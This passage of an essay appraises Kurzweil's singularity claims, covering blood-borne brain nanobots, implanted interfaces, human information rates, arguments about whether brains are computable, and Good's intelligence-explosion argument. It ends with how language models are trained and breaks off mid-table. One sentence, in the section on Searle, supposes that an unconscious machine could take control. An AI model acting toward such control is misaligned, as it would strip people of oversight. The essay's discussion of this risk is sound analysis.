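Linden also pointed out that each robot needs power. The brain uses 20 watts, or about a quarter of a nanowatt (a billionth of a watt) per neuron. If each robot used a nanowatt, ten billion of them would add ten watts of heat. The brain's blood supply could carry that heat away while warming by only about 0.2 °C, so a nanowatt is a reasonable amount of power for each robot.

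Sugar in the blood is the obvious fuel, but existing fuel cells fall far short. In 2012, Benjamin Rapoport and colleagues built one for brain implants that produced a steady 3.4 microwatts per square centimetre. Covering the whole surface of a seven-micrometre sphere with it would yield

1.5 × 10⁻⁶ cm² × 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ W/cm² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹² W

which is about 200 times too little. Living cells extract far more energy from sugar in the same space, so physics does not rule out a better design.

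Even a nanowatt would not power much radio traffic. An efficient short-range radio uses very roughly a billionth of a joule per bit, so the robot could send one bit per second if it did nothing else. Reporting the time and source of a single spike takes perhaps 20 bits.

The antenna is another difficulty. Antennas work best when they are about half as long as the wavelength they transmit. For a seven-micrometre robot, that means infrared waves 14 micrometres long, which the water in tissue absorbs within a tenth of a millimetre. Radio waves are longer and travel further, but such a small antenna transmits them very inefficiently. The robots might relay messages through their neighbours, or use ultrasound or shorter infrared waves, which penetrate tissue better.

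In 2025, researchers at Cornell University and their partners described a wireless implant about 300 micrometres long and 70 wide. It runs on light and sends out its recordings as pulses of infrared light. It worked in mice for about a year, but its length is over 40 times the width of Linden's robot, and someone has to place it in the brain.

Linden's last practical objection was that microglia, the brain's immune cells, would attack and engulf the robots. Robots that stay in the capillaries would mostly avoid microglia but would face other defences. Proteins in the blood stick to foreign surfaces within seconds and mark them for removal by immune cells in the liver and spleen. The spleen also forces blood cells through slits only a micrometre or two wide, which filter out cells that have become too stiff and would filter out a rigid robot too.

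Linden concluded that these problems were enormous but not fundamentally unsolvable, which still seems right. A softer robot would help with two of them, and several others look easier for something that works like a living cell.

### Jones's objections to tiny machines

Linden wrote about robots in the brain, while the physicist Richard Jones has asked whether such robots could work in any watery environment. Kurzweil's 2005 book relies on the ideas of K. Eric Drexler, an engineer whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* proposed building machines atom by atom. Drexler imagined gears, bearings and robot arms made of rigid materials such as diamond, with each part a few millionths of a millimetre across. He argued that cells already contain superb molecular machines made of soft, unpromising materials, so engineers with better materials should be able to build much better ones.

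Jones answered this argument in *The future of nanotechnology*, a 2004 article in Physics World. He agreed that cells prove sophisticated tiny machines are possible, but thought Drexler had drawn the wrong lesson from them. Engineers cannot just shrink a submarine, because its surroundings behave differently at that scale.

At this scale, viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flow, matters far more than momentum. If a seven-micrometre robot swimming at a millimetre per second switched off its motor, it would stop within about three nanometres. Surfaces also attract one another strongly at short distances, so a tiny submarine would probably stick to the first thing it touched. Water molecules constantly bombard everything, causing the random jostling known as Brownian motion.

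Brownian motion matters more for smaller objects. It would move the seven-micrometre robot only about a third of a micrometre in a second, which is a minor problem. A loose part seven nanometres wide would move further than its own width in a millionth of a second. Jones's point about Brownian motion therefore applies mainly to a robot's internal machinery, or to the molecule-sized robots that Kurzweil now describes.

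Jones argued that cells make use of these conditions. Their molecules self-assemble by colliding at random and sticking in the right places, and their motors work by changing shape. He recommended building with soft materials in the same way, by borrowing parts from living cells or imitating them. In an article for IEEE Spectrum's 2008 singularity issue, which the Foresight Institute quotes, he wrote that future nanobots might have to be more biological than robotic. He doubted that rigid machines could keep working in the body, where sticky proteins would clog their gears. He thought such machines would have almost no economic importance if they ran only in a cold vacuum.

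### The replies to Jones

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, replied that Jones had never shown that such machines are impossible. The magazine said on its contents page that the machines "violate the laws of physics", but Jones had written in his book that he did not think Drexler's approach fundamentally contradicted any physical law. He repeated this in 2004 and added that Drexler's approach was the least likely to produce results.

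Drexler had considered random motion in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). He treated each part as if a spring held it in place. Heat makes the part wobble around its position by a typical distance of

x = √(k_B T / k_s)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and k_s is the stiffness of the spring. At body temperature, a part held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by 0.02 nanometres, about a tenth of the width of an atom. With a hundredth of that stiffness, more like that of a soft protein, it wobbles ten times as far. This is why Drexler wanted rigid materials. His defenders add that some microscopes already position their tips to within an atom's width at room temperature, and that a nanobot could keep its gears in a sealed vacuum.

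These replies answer part of Jones's objection. Stiff parts can be precise despite Brownian motion, and a sealed shell would keep proteins out of the gears. But a nanobot that senses neurons needs an outer surface in contact with the blood, and proteins would still stick to that surface. The microscopes are also weak evidence for independent robots, because they are large machines that hold a tiny tip from outside. Drexler is less sure of his early idea of small mobile machines than of his later plans for precise manufacturing, according to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*.

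Jones and Drexler agree more than their supporters sometimes suggest. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), Jones shares Drexler's preference for starting with soft materials such as DNA, though they disagree about whether soft machines could then build hard ones. Jones said it was completely unclear how anyone would make that transition, but he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds.

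So far, events have supported Jones. In *The slow road to digital matter*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he recalls that Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025. Jones sees little progress on six practical obstacles he identified in 2005. Chemists have built molecular motors, and other researchers have folded DNA into precisely designed structures, but both methods borrow more from biology than from mechanical engineering. He considers the fatty particles that carry messenger RNA in Covid vaccines a success for soft machines. These particles assemble themselves and release the RNA inside cells, but they do not steer, compute or transmit information.

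Some of Drexler's supporters blame the slow progress on hostile scientists who directed funding elsewhere. Jones replies that nobody could have stopped the whole world from working on Drexler's machines, and asks why China hasn't built them by now if they are easy to make. He also doubts that advanced AI will make the idea work if its basic design principles are wrong. AI may speed up his own approach more, since it is already very good at designing proteins.

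### Devices that people have built

Engineers have made much more progress with surgically implanted brain-computer interfaces. The most common kind records activity in the part of the brain that controls movement. A program learns which patterns occur when the user tries to move or speak, then turns new patterns into cursor movements or words.

| Device | Electrodes | Position | Tested in | Reported rate |
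|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stentrode, made by Synchron | 16 | Inside a large vein | People | 14–20 letters a minute, with an eye tracker moving the cursor |
| Speech implant at the University of California, Davis (2024) | 256 | In the cortex | A man with motor neurone disease | About 32 words a minute |
| Neuralink's first human implant (2024) | 1,024 | In the cortex | People | About 8 bits per second for cursor control |
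| Connexus, made by Paradromics | 421 | In the cortex | Sheep, with a human study under way | More than 200 bits per second in sheep |
| BISC, developed at Columbia University (2025) | 65,536, of which it can record from 1,024 at once | On the surface of the cortex | Pigs and monkeys | 100 million bits per second of raw data |

The rates in the table measure different things. Neuralink's figure counts deliberate choices, and the company's engineers scored about ten bits per second on the same task with an ordinary mouse. Paradromics played sounds to sheep and tested how well a program could identify the sounds from the sheep's brain signals. This measures information that entered the brain through the ears, which a person could not necessarily produce at will. Columbia's figure is the speed of the wireless link, which carries much electrical activity that nobody can interpret. Paradromics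 (2026) was advancing its first human study in July 2026, which should allow a fairer comparison with Neuralink.

The Stentrode comes closest to Kurzweil's route through the blood vessels. Doctors insert it through a vein in the neck and push it up to a large vein beside the motor cortex, where it expands against the vessel wall. The patient avoids open brain surgery, but the device is several centimetres long, too large to enter a capillary, and detects only the combined activity of many neurons.

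An experiment at MIT came nearer to a nanobot. In 2025, Deblina Sarkar and colleagues reported attaching electronic devices smaller than a cell to living immune cells called monocytes and injecting them into the blood of mice. Monocytes leave the blood where they detect inflammation, and they carried the devices into an area deep in the brain that the researchers had inflamed as a target. When the team shone near-infrared light on the head, the devices turned it into electricity and stimulated nearby neurons.

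The cells solved several of the problems that Linden raised. They squeezed through tissue without cutting it, and they hid the electronics from the immune system. They are also a good example of the biological approach that Jones recommended. But the electronics only turn light into a small current and do not record, compute or send messages. A healthy human brain also has no inflamed spot to guide the cells, and light has much further to travel in a human head than in a mouse's. MIT Media Lab's *Merging Brain and AI at the Nanoscale* presents the work chiefly as a way to treat neurological disease, but also suggests that it could change how people relate to AI.

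Kurzweil himself became an adviser in September 2026 to Subsense, a company taking another route, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026). Subsense wants to deliver charged nanoparticles to the brain through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would then use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The company was still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed was a non-working mock-up. Unlike Kurzweil's nanobots, the particles would have no motors or computers of their own.

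### Ten bits per second

At the Subsense event, Kurzweil said that external devices such as smartphones slow down people's access to the power of AI. This assumes that the connection between the brain and the phone is the bottleneck, but Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that people themselves are the bottleneck.

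They estimated how much information people express in their behaviour. A skilled typist produces about 120 words a minute, with five letters to a word. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information:

120 words × 5 letters × 1 bit ÷ 60 seconds = 10 bits per second

They found similar rates in very different activities. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studies the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so remembering one takes 65 bits, and the champion absorbs about 12 bits per second. Their estimates for other tasks range from about 5 bits per second for memorizing random binary digits to about 50 for recognizing objects. The cone cells of one eye, by contrast, take in more than a billion bits per second.

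Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain discards nearly all of what the senses detect and handles deliberate tasks one at a time. They predict that if Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink, connected his brain to a computer, he would communicate at about ten bits per second, and they suggest he might as well use a telephone.

By their figures, a healthy phone user would gain only a little from an implant. People type on phones at about 36 words a minute, or three bits per second, and speak at about 13 bits per second. A perfect implant, at ten bits per second, might therefore be three or four times as fast as typing but no faster than speaking. The same rate would be an enormous improvement for someone who cannot move or speak.

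*The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), by the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, argues that Zheng and Meister's estimate leaves out the unconscious control of the body. A person who is walking and talking is constantly adjusting dozens of muscles in response to small disturbances, and a word count doesn't capture those adjustments. The objection is right about the brain as a whole. It gives less support to Kurzweil's complaint about smartphones, because people instruct computers through deliberate choices, which are what Zheng and Meister measured.

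Output is also a doubtful measure of thought. A chess player may think for ten minutes and then make a move that takes only about five bits to specify. Zheng and Meister try to address this with the game Twenty Questions, in which twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one of about a million things. Players usually need a few seconds to think of something, which again suggests a rate of around ten bits per second or less. But this measures only the player's final choice, and the brain may do a vast amount of work to reach it.

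### Adding to the brain

Kurzweil can also reply that he wants to expand the brain itself, not just speed up its communication with computers. He proposes to add artificial layers to the neocortex, the part of the cortex most involved in language and reasoning, so that a person would think with both the old layers and the new ones. Zheng and Meister's limit applies to existing brains, and a brain with new parts might not share it.

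About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the cortex, which gives some idea of how many connections an artificial layer would need. To match that number, engineers would have to multiply Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes by about 200,000, which is nearly 18 doublings. The best-known human implant had 96 electrodes in 2004, so the number has doubled about every six years. At that rate, 18 doublings would take about a century. If the number doubled every year, engineers would reach 200 million by about 2042, in time for Kurzweil's singularity.

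A smaller number might be enough, as it was for cochlear implants, but those implants rely on the auditory nerve, which already carries sound to parts of the brain that can process it. Nobody knows what signals an artificial layer should send to the parts of the brain used for reasoning, or how to interpret what comes back. Nordmann similarly argued in 2008 that a true link between mind and machine would require knowing much more about how particular thoughts correspond to brain processes. The brain might learn to use the new layers by trial and error, but no experiment has yet shown this for anything as complicated as reasoning.

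The best evidence that an implant can improve thinking comes from research on memory, and the improvement did not depend on a fast connection. In 2018, Robert Hampson, Ted Berger and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. They recorded the patterns of spikes that occurred when each patient remembered a picture, and used a mathematical model to predict what the pattern should be on later attempts. Stimulating the hippocampus with the predicted pattern improved the patients' scores by about 35%. The researchers did not need to know what the patterns meant. But many of the patients had poor memories to begin with, and the implant helped them do something their brains could already do.

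## Whether a brain can be computed at all

The obstacles to scanning, copying and enhancing brains are mostly practical, and better tools might remove them. Some critics think better tools would not help, because Kurzweil misunderstands what kind of thing a brain is. Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University, said in 2013 that "the brain is not computable" and called the singularity hot air. He is not hostile to technology; the journalist Kathleen Miles reports that he developed the brain-controlled exoskeleton that a paraplegic man wore to take the opening kick of the 2014 World Cup.

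Calling a brain "not computable" can mean at least four things. The brain might be unpredictable. It might be analog, working with continuously varying quantities instead of digits. It might do something that no Turing machine can simulate. (A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealized computer of 1936, which has unlimited time and memory and can do anything an ordinary computer can.) Or a computer might simulate the brain perfectly and still have no experiences. Critics often switch between these claims, which have very different consequences.

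| Claim about the brain | Would it rule out superhuman machines? | Would it rule out copying a person into a digital computer? |
|---|---|---|
| It is unpredictable | No | No, though the copy and the original would soon behave differently |
| It is analog | No | No, if small errors do not matter |
| No Turing machine can simulate it | Only if superhuman abilities need the uncomputable part and engineers cannot build it | Yes, if the uncomputable part matters to the mind |
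| A simulation of it would not be conscious | No | The copy might act like the person, but the person would not survive in it |

### Evolution and prediction

Nicolelis set out his reasons in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), a short book with the mathematician Ronald Cicurel. Pacífico and Dantas (2023), who reviewed it for a Brazilian medical journal, describe Cicurel as a founder of Blue Brain, the best-known attempt to simulate a brain. The Nicolelis Lab presents the book as a manifesto against predictions that machines will soon replace humans.

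Nicolelis draws one reason from evolution. He told Miles that the brain is an organism, not a mechanism, and that humans would not appear if evolution ran again. Nobody drew up a blueprint for the brain, and he thinks people cannot reverse engineer something they did not build. But the heart also evolved without a blueprint, and engineers have learned enough about it to build artificial ones. The accidents of evolution make it hard to predict which organs will exist, but they don't make existing organs harder to study.

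The philosopher David Chalmers, by contrast, argues that if evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, people should be able to produce it too. This summary of his argument comes from *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), a guide to a journal symposium on his work. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a weakness in the argument. Evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and only the planets where it succeeded would have observers.

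Nicolelis also compares the brain to the weather and the stock market, whose behaviour departs from the equations meant to predict it. He points out that nobody can forecast, second by second, what a person will search for online. That is true, but a system can be unpredictable and still be easy to compute. A standard example is the rule

x → 4x(1 − x)

applied over and over to a number between 0 and 1. A small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step. Two starting values that differ by one part in ten billion therefore have almost nothing in common after about 33 steps, yet a pocket calculator can apply the rule.

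A weather program can produce realistic storms even though it cannot predict whether it will rain in Lisbon on a given day next year. Similarly, a simulated brain could think like its original without making the same search tomorrow. Even two physically identical brains would soon diverge. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had raised chaos as a difficulty years earlier, and Kurzweil (2001) replied in *One Half of an Argument* that chaotic processes drive pattern recognition in the brain and that engineers can use them in machines too.

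In the same interview, Nicolelis said that a computer always gives the same answer to the same situation, and that text composed by a computer would have no metaphors or irony. Both claims are outdated. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same prompt, and they use metaphors and irony.

### Analog brains and noise

The voltage across a neuron's membrane and the concentrations of the chemicals around it vary continuously. A digital computer has to round these quantities off. Whether the rounding matters depends on how precisely the brain controls them.

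Suppose that a neuron's voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and that random fluctuations blur it by about one millivolt. Other parts of the cell can then distinguish only about 100 levels, which is

log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits

of information. An ordinary high-precision number in a computer has 53 bits, so the rounding error would be about a hundred trillion times smaller than the noise. Chaos might magnify that error until the simulation departed from the original, but it would magnify the noise too. The simulation would then do something the brain might equally well have done, provided that its artificial noise had the right statistics.

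Noise also weakens the best theoretical case for analog computing. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann proved that an idealized neural network can compute things no Turing machine can, if its connection strengths have infinitely many meaningful digits. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed that even a little noise removes this advantage, and a synapse that is reliable to only a few bits is too noisy to preserve it.

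Kurzweil accepts that the brain is largely analog. In a debate at MIT in November 2006, recorded in KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006), he said that programmers can model its chemical processes digitally at whatever level of detail they need, and that engineers could build analog chips if that proved too expensive.

### What no Turing machine can do

There are well-defined problems that no computer can solve. The most famous is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved that no single program can do this correctly in every case. A brain that could do so would be what Nicolelis and Cicurel call a "hypercomputer", according to *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016), a blogger's summary of their book.

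Nicolelis complains, with some justification, that computer scientists misuse the Church-Turing thesis. The thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following fixed rules. It does not mention brains or physics. People who expect to simulate a brain need a stronger claim, the physical Church-Turing thesis, which is that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process as closely as desired. Nobody has proved this, and perhaps nobody can. But according to *Turing is among us*, nobody has yet invented a mechanical computing process that a Turing machine cannot, in theory, approximate to any precision.

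Nicolelis and Cicurel propose the brain's electromagnetic fields as an exception. In their theory, the bundles of nerve fibres in the brain's white matter act as "biological coils" whose fields combine across the whole brain, influence the neurons in turn and produce the mind. They describe the neurons' spikes as the digital half of this system and the fields as the analog half, which they consider uncomputable.

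The brain does produce electromagnetic fields, and experiments on slices of brain tissue show that electric fields can shift the timing of spikes. But engineers already compute electromagnetic fields when they design antennas and motors, so a model that needed the brain's fields would be larger and slower but still possible. The magnetic part probably doesn't matter much. People think normally inside hospital scanners whose steady field is over a trillion times stronger than the one the brain produces outside the skull, although a steady field might disturb neurons less than a changing one.

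Singularity Weblog's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* mentions 23 predictions by which scientists could refute the theory. The two given in the blogger's summary are that the coils should stop working in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and that more complex brains should have more white matter. Most other theories would predict much the same, because white matter carries signals between distant regions. Neither prediction tests whether anything in the brain is uncomputable.

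The two men also distinguish ordinary information, which consists only of symbols, from "Gödelian" information, which carries meaning and which they think Turing machines cannot handle. This is a claim about understanding, and even if it is correct, a computer might still reproduce everything a brain does with meaningful information.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has a much more careful argument that the brain does something uncomputable. It starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Let F be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules from which a computer could list every theorem. If F is consistent and covers basic arithmetic, there is a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". F cannot prove G(F), so G(F) is true. Anyone who knows that F is consistent can see that G(F) is true, and therefore knows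 something that F cannot prove.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a human mind must surpass any machine. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, explains the gap in such arguments. A consistent formal system F can prove that if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence G(F) is true, but it cannot prove that F is consistent. A system that captured all of a person's reasoning might be as complicated as a brain, and there is no reason to think that the person could tell whether it was consistent. Penrose answers that people could check its axioms and rules one at a time. But a simulated brain does not consist of neat axioms, and translating it into that form might produce rules as complicated as the brain.

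Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) also contains a subtler argument, which Chalmers thought most commentators had missed. In simplified form:

1. Suppose that my mathematical reasoning is captured by a system F, or "I am F" for short.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F".
3. The sentence G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
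4. But I have just established it using only my own reasoning and the assumption that I am F, which is all that F′ contains.

This is a contradiction. Penrose blames the assumption in step 1, but Chalmers blames the claim in step 2 that I know my reasoning is sound. He shows that this claim leads to a contradiction even for a mind that is not a computer. For example, a sentence G could mean "I do not believe G". If I believed G, I would be mistaken. So if I am certain that I am never mistaken, I can conclude that I do not believe G. But that is what G means, so I now believe G, and I am mistaken.

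Penrose (1996) replied that the paradox arises only if the mind may judge sentences of every kind. He restricted his argument to statements that a particular computation never halts. To show that a mind limited to such statements can trust itself, he described an imaginary one that always knows whether they are true.

That imaginary mind avoids the paradox because it is not computable. If my beliefs are the output of a program, then "I do not believe G" means that a search through that output for G never ends. That statement is of the permitted kind, so the paradox returns. A computable mathematician therefore cannot be certain of being sound, though an uncomputable one perhaps could be. Penrose has to show that human mathematicians have this certainty. He writes that the whole point of proof is to instil belief, but people can believe in a method that turns out to be faulty. The logician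 Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms of his life's work until 1902, when Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

Even if Penrose is right about mathematics, his conclusion requires new physics, because a Turing machine can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, though sometimes extremely slowly. He suggests that an undiscovered process linking quantum theory and gravity operates in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1995) summarizes Penrose as holding that nobody can understand natural minds or build artificial ones without such physics. On this view, people might still build artificial minds by using the new physics.

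### Chalmers's argument from emulation

In 2010 Chalmers published a philosophical analysis of the singularity that aims to make critics say exactly which step they reject. Awret sets out its argument from emulation, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine within centuries.
3. An emulation of it would have human-level intelligence.
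4. So, unless something such as a disaster prevents it, there will be human-level AI within centuries.

According to Awret, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield rejects the first two premises because she considers the brain non-computational. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen seems to reject them too, arguing that a brain cannot be separated from its surroundings. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denies that anyone can simulate microscopic physical processes arbitrarily closely.

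Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply*. If a brain needs a body and a culture, he wrote, engineers can simulate those as well or put the AI in a robot. As for complexity, he expects good simulations of individual cells, their connections and their ability to change by the end of this century. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall structure, and a third for the body and its environment. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". They support the possibility of an emulation but not Kurzweil's timeline, which requires a detailed understanding of the brain long before 2045.

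Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, objected that humans are above the level of Turing machines and that machines at that level can never create anything above it. Chalmers gave several answers, two of which would apply even if Nicolelis or Penrose were right. First, mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein differ enormously in intelligence, and as far as anyone knows, ordinary computation could account for those differences. There may also be plenty of room for intelligence above Einstein's. Second, if human brains use an uncomputable process, then such a process exists in nature, and engineers may be able to build it into a machine.

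An uncomputable brain would not by itself make superhuman machines impossible. Nicolelis believes it would. Electronic Design's *Neuroscientist offers warning on brain-machine interface* quotes him as writing that digital technology "will never surpass what our brains can do". To support this claim, he would have to show that tasks such as designing a drug or a better computer require the uncomputable process. A machine might do them by another method, just as a calculator does arithmetic differently from a brain.

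Chalmers's argument leads only to human-level AI, because making a brain emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. To get superhuman intelligence from an emulation, people would have to run it faster, run many copies, modify it or learn from it how to build something better.

### A simulation without a mind

The philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer might simulate the brain but denied that simulation alone would give it understanding. In his Chinese room argument of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back symbols that Chinese speakers take for intelligent answers. The man does what a computer does when it runs a program, without understanding the questions or his answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

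The computer scientist David Gelernter defended a similar view in the MIT debate that KurzweilAI transcribed. He argued that software, unlike a mind, can move from one machine to another. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, and Gelernter saw no reason why this would create a new consciousness. Kurzweil replied that the rules for conversing in Chinese would be immensely complex, and that consciousness emerges from such complexity in a system as parallel as the brain. Gelernter pointed out that parallel processing only adds speed, since one processor can do the work of a billion if it has enough time.

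Kurzweil's better reply was that Searle's reasoning would also prove that brains have no understanding. Neurons manipulate chemicals with no more understanding than the man has of his symbols, whether there is one neuron or a hundred billion. Gelernter answered that the chemicals themselves may matter. Painters once depended on lapis lazuli for ultramarine, and until chemists made a substitute, nobody had grounds for assuming that one was possible. He added that when a computer simulates a rainstorm, nobody gets wet. Kurzweil responded that if a computer simulates creativity, "you'll get real ideas out".

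Both comparisons are sound, but Kurzweil's concerns capability and Gelernter's concerns consciousness. An idea is just as useful whether or not its source is conscious, so Kurzweil's reply is enough to defend machine capability, but it does not show that a machine producing ideas would be conscious. Gelernter himself said that software could produce powerful unconscious intelligence. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who chaired the debate, asked each man what evidence would change his mind, and neither named any.

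Kurzweil told Lanier in *One Half of an Argument* that no instrument could detect consciousness without philosophical assumptions built into it. He expects people to accept sufficiently convincing machines as conscious, but their acceptance wouldn't show that the machines are conscious.

Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes. If the resulting artificial brain had no experiences, the person's experiences must either have vanished when a single neuron was replaced or have faded while the person sincerely reported that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe and concludes that the experiences would probably remain. According to Awret, Greenfield grants that the scenario is logical but considers it meaningless in reality. The argument also assumes that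 chips can reproduce everything a neuron does, so it cannot persuade anyone who thinks neurons are uncomputable.

Neuroscientists disagree about this as well. Tononi argues, in a theory Koch also supports, that consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware. Both now hold that an ordinary digital computer would not be conscious even if it simulated a brain perfectly, although hardware built more like a brain might be.

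Searle's argument matters most for the merger that Kurzweil predicts. If Searle is right, people who replaced their brains with software would be ending their lives, and nobody could tell from their behaviour. His argument makes no difference to the dangers that Good and Vinge described, because an unconscious machine could take control just as well as a conscious one.

### Kurzweil's theory of the cortex

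Critics who don't object to the idea that a brain can be computed have also accused Kurzweil of misunderstanding what the brain does. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), the book that Koch reviewed, Kurzweil proposed that the neocortex consists of about 300 million pattern recognizers, each made of roughly 100 neurons, arranged in a hierarchy. Recognizers at the bottom detect simple shapes such as the crossbar of an A. Those above them detect letters, then words, and eventually irony or beauty. Signals also travel downwards. When a recognizer for "apple" has received A, P, P and L, it signals to the recognizer for E that an E is likely, and that recognizer will then respond even to a smudged one.

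The psychologist Gary Marcus reviewed Kurzweil's book for *The New Yorker* in November 2012. He found its theory neither new nor tested. Kunihiko Fukushima had built a hierarchical pattern recognizer in 1980, and the inventor Jeff Hawkins had published a similar theory of the cortex in 2004. Marcus thought Kurzweil should have built a computer model of his theory and compared its behaviour with real people's. He added that existing programs of this type worked well only in narrow tasks such as reading handwritten postcodes.

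Unlike Nicolelis, Marcus argues that the brain is a computer. In *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (Marcus, 2015), he defends this view against neuroscientists who reject or ignore it. He objects that Kurzweil has not worked out what kind of computer the brain is.

The philosopher Colin McGinn, who reviewed Kurzweil's book for *The New York Review of Books* in 2013, objected that pattern recognition covers only a small part of the mind. Feeling pain, being in a bad mood, deciding to act and imagining something that is not there do not look like recognizing patterns. He also accused Kurzweil of treating neurons like little people, arguing that it is the person who recognizes a letter, while neurons only undergo electrical and chemical changes.

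McGinn's complaint about language is the weaker of his two objections. Engineers say that a smoke alarm detects smoke without supposing that it has a mind, and Kurzweil can use "recognize" in the same sense. McGinn's objection about scope is stronger, because Kurzweil promises a whole mind in his title but his theory covers one part of the brain. Kurzweil could answer that the older parts of the brain supply moods and drives, but then anyone building a mind would need a theory of those parts too.

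Marcus's remark about narrow tasks was out of date almost at once. In the autumn of 2012, a many-layered neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and similar networks later handled speech and language. This supports Kurzweil's belief that hierarchies of pattern recognizers can do a great deal. It is little evidence that the cortex works as he describes, because engineers trained these networks with a method that most neuroscientists doubt the brain uses in the same form. Marcus's main criticism, that Kurzweil presented a plausible design for a machine as a discovery about the brain, therefore still holds.

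## Intelligent machines that do not copy the brain

The difficulties of understanding, copying and extending a brain matter much less to someone who only wants to build a machine that outperforms people. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have pursued that goal with artificial neural networks that draw little on recent neuroscience, and by late 2026 their systems were doing a substantial part of the work of developing better ones.

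### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good stated his argument for an intelligence explosion in a few lines. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine will therefore design machines better than people can.
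4. Some of the machines it designs will be better designers than it is.
5. This will keep happening, in steps large and quick enough to leave human intelligence far behind.

None of these premises refers to the brain. Good wrote that designers would need to understand the brain or human thought better, but this concerns how they might make premise 1 true. Ignorance of the brain could therefore delay the explosion only by delaying the first machine, and only if nobody finds another way to build it.

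Premise 1 is also stronger than necessary for the argument. A machine that was excellent at designing machines could start the same chain even if it was very bad at poetry.

Premises 4 and 5 are the doubtful ones. A machine might beat every human engineer and still be unable to improve on itself. Even if it could, each improvement might be smaller than the last. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the next 2.5% better, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no reason to think the gains would stay large.

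### Breakthroughs and the complexity brake

Allen and Greaves thought programmers were unlikely to create human-level AI from scratch by 2045. According to AI Impacts, they held that AI research was far from this goal and not improving exponentially, and that the complexity brake applied to it as well as to neuroscience. They complained that AI programs were brittle. A chess program could not use its skill in any other game, and a medical program with extensive knowledge of anatomy could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance.

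This was a fair description in 2011. Progress after that did depend on breakthroughs whose dates nobody could have predicted by extrapolating a curve, including the image-recognition network of 2012 and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017.

But the complexity brake has not worked as Allen and Greaves expected. It is a serious problem for programmers who write down knowledge piece by piece, because each new piece has to fit with all the others. Training avoids most of that work. A modern language model can answer the question even though nobody wrote it a rule about tightrope walkers. Its developers understand the training procedure much better than the program it produces.

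### How a language model learns

A language model is a large artificial neural network that reads and produces text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes two stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, the network works through an enormous body of text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then calculates a penalty, called the loss:

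loss = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one quarter costs 2 bits, and a probability of one half costs 1 bit. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how a small change in each of the network's connection strengths would affect the loss, and the program adjusts all of them slightly in the direction that reduces it. After trillions of tokens, the network has picked up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of them help to predict text.

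The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as writing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This stage can greatly improve a model without improving its predictions of text. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

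| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
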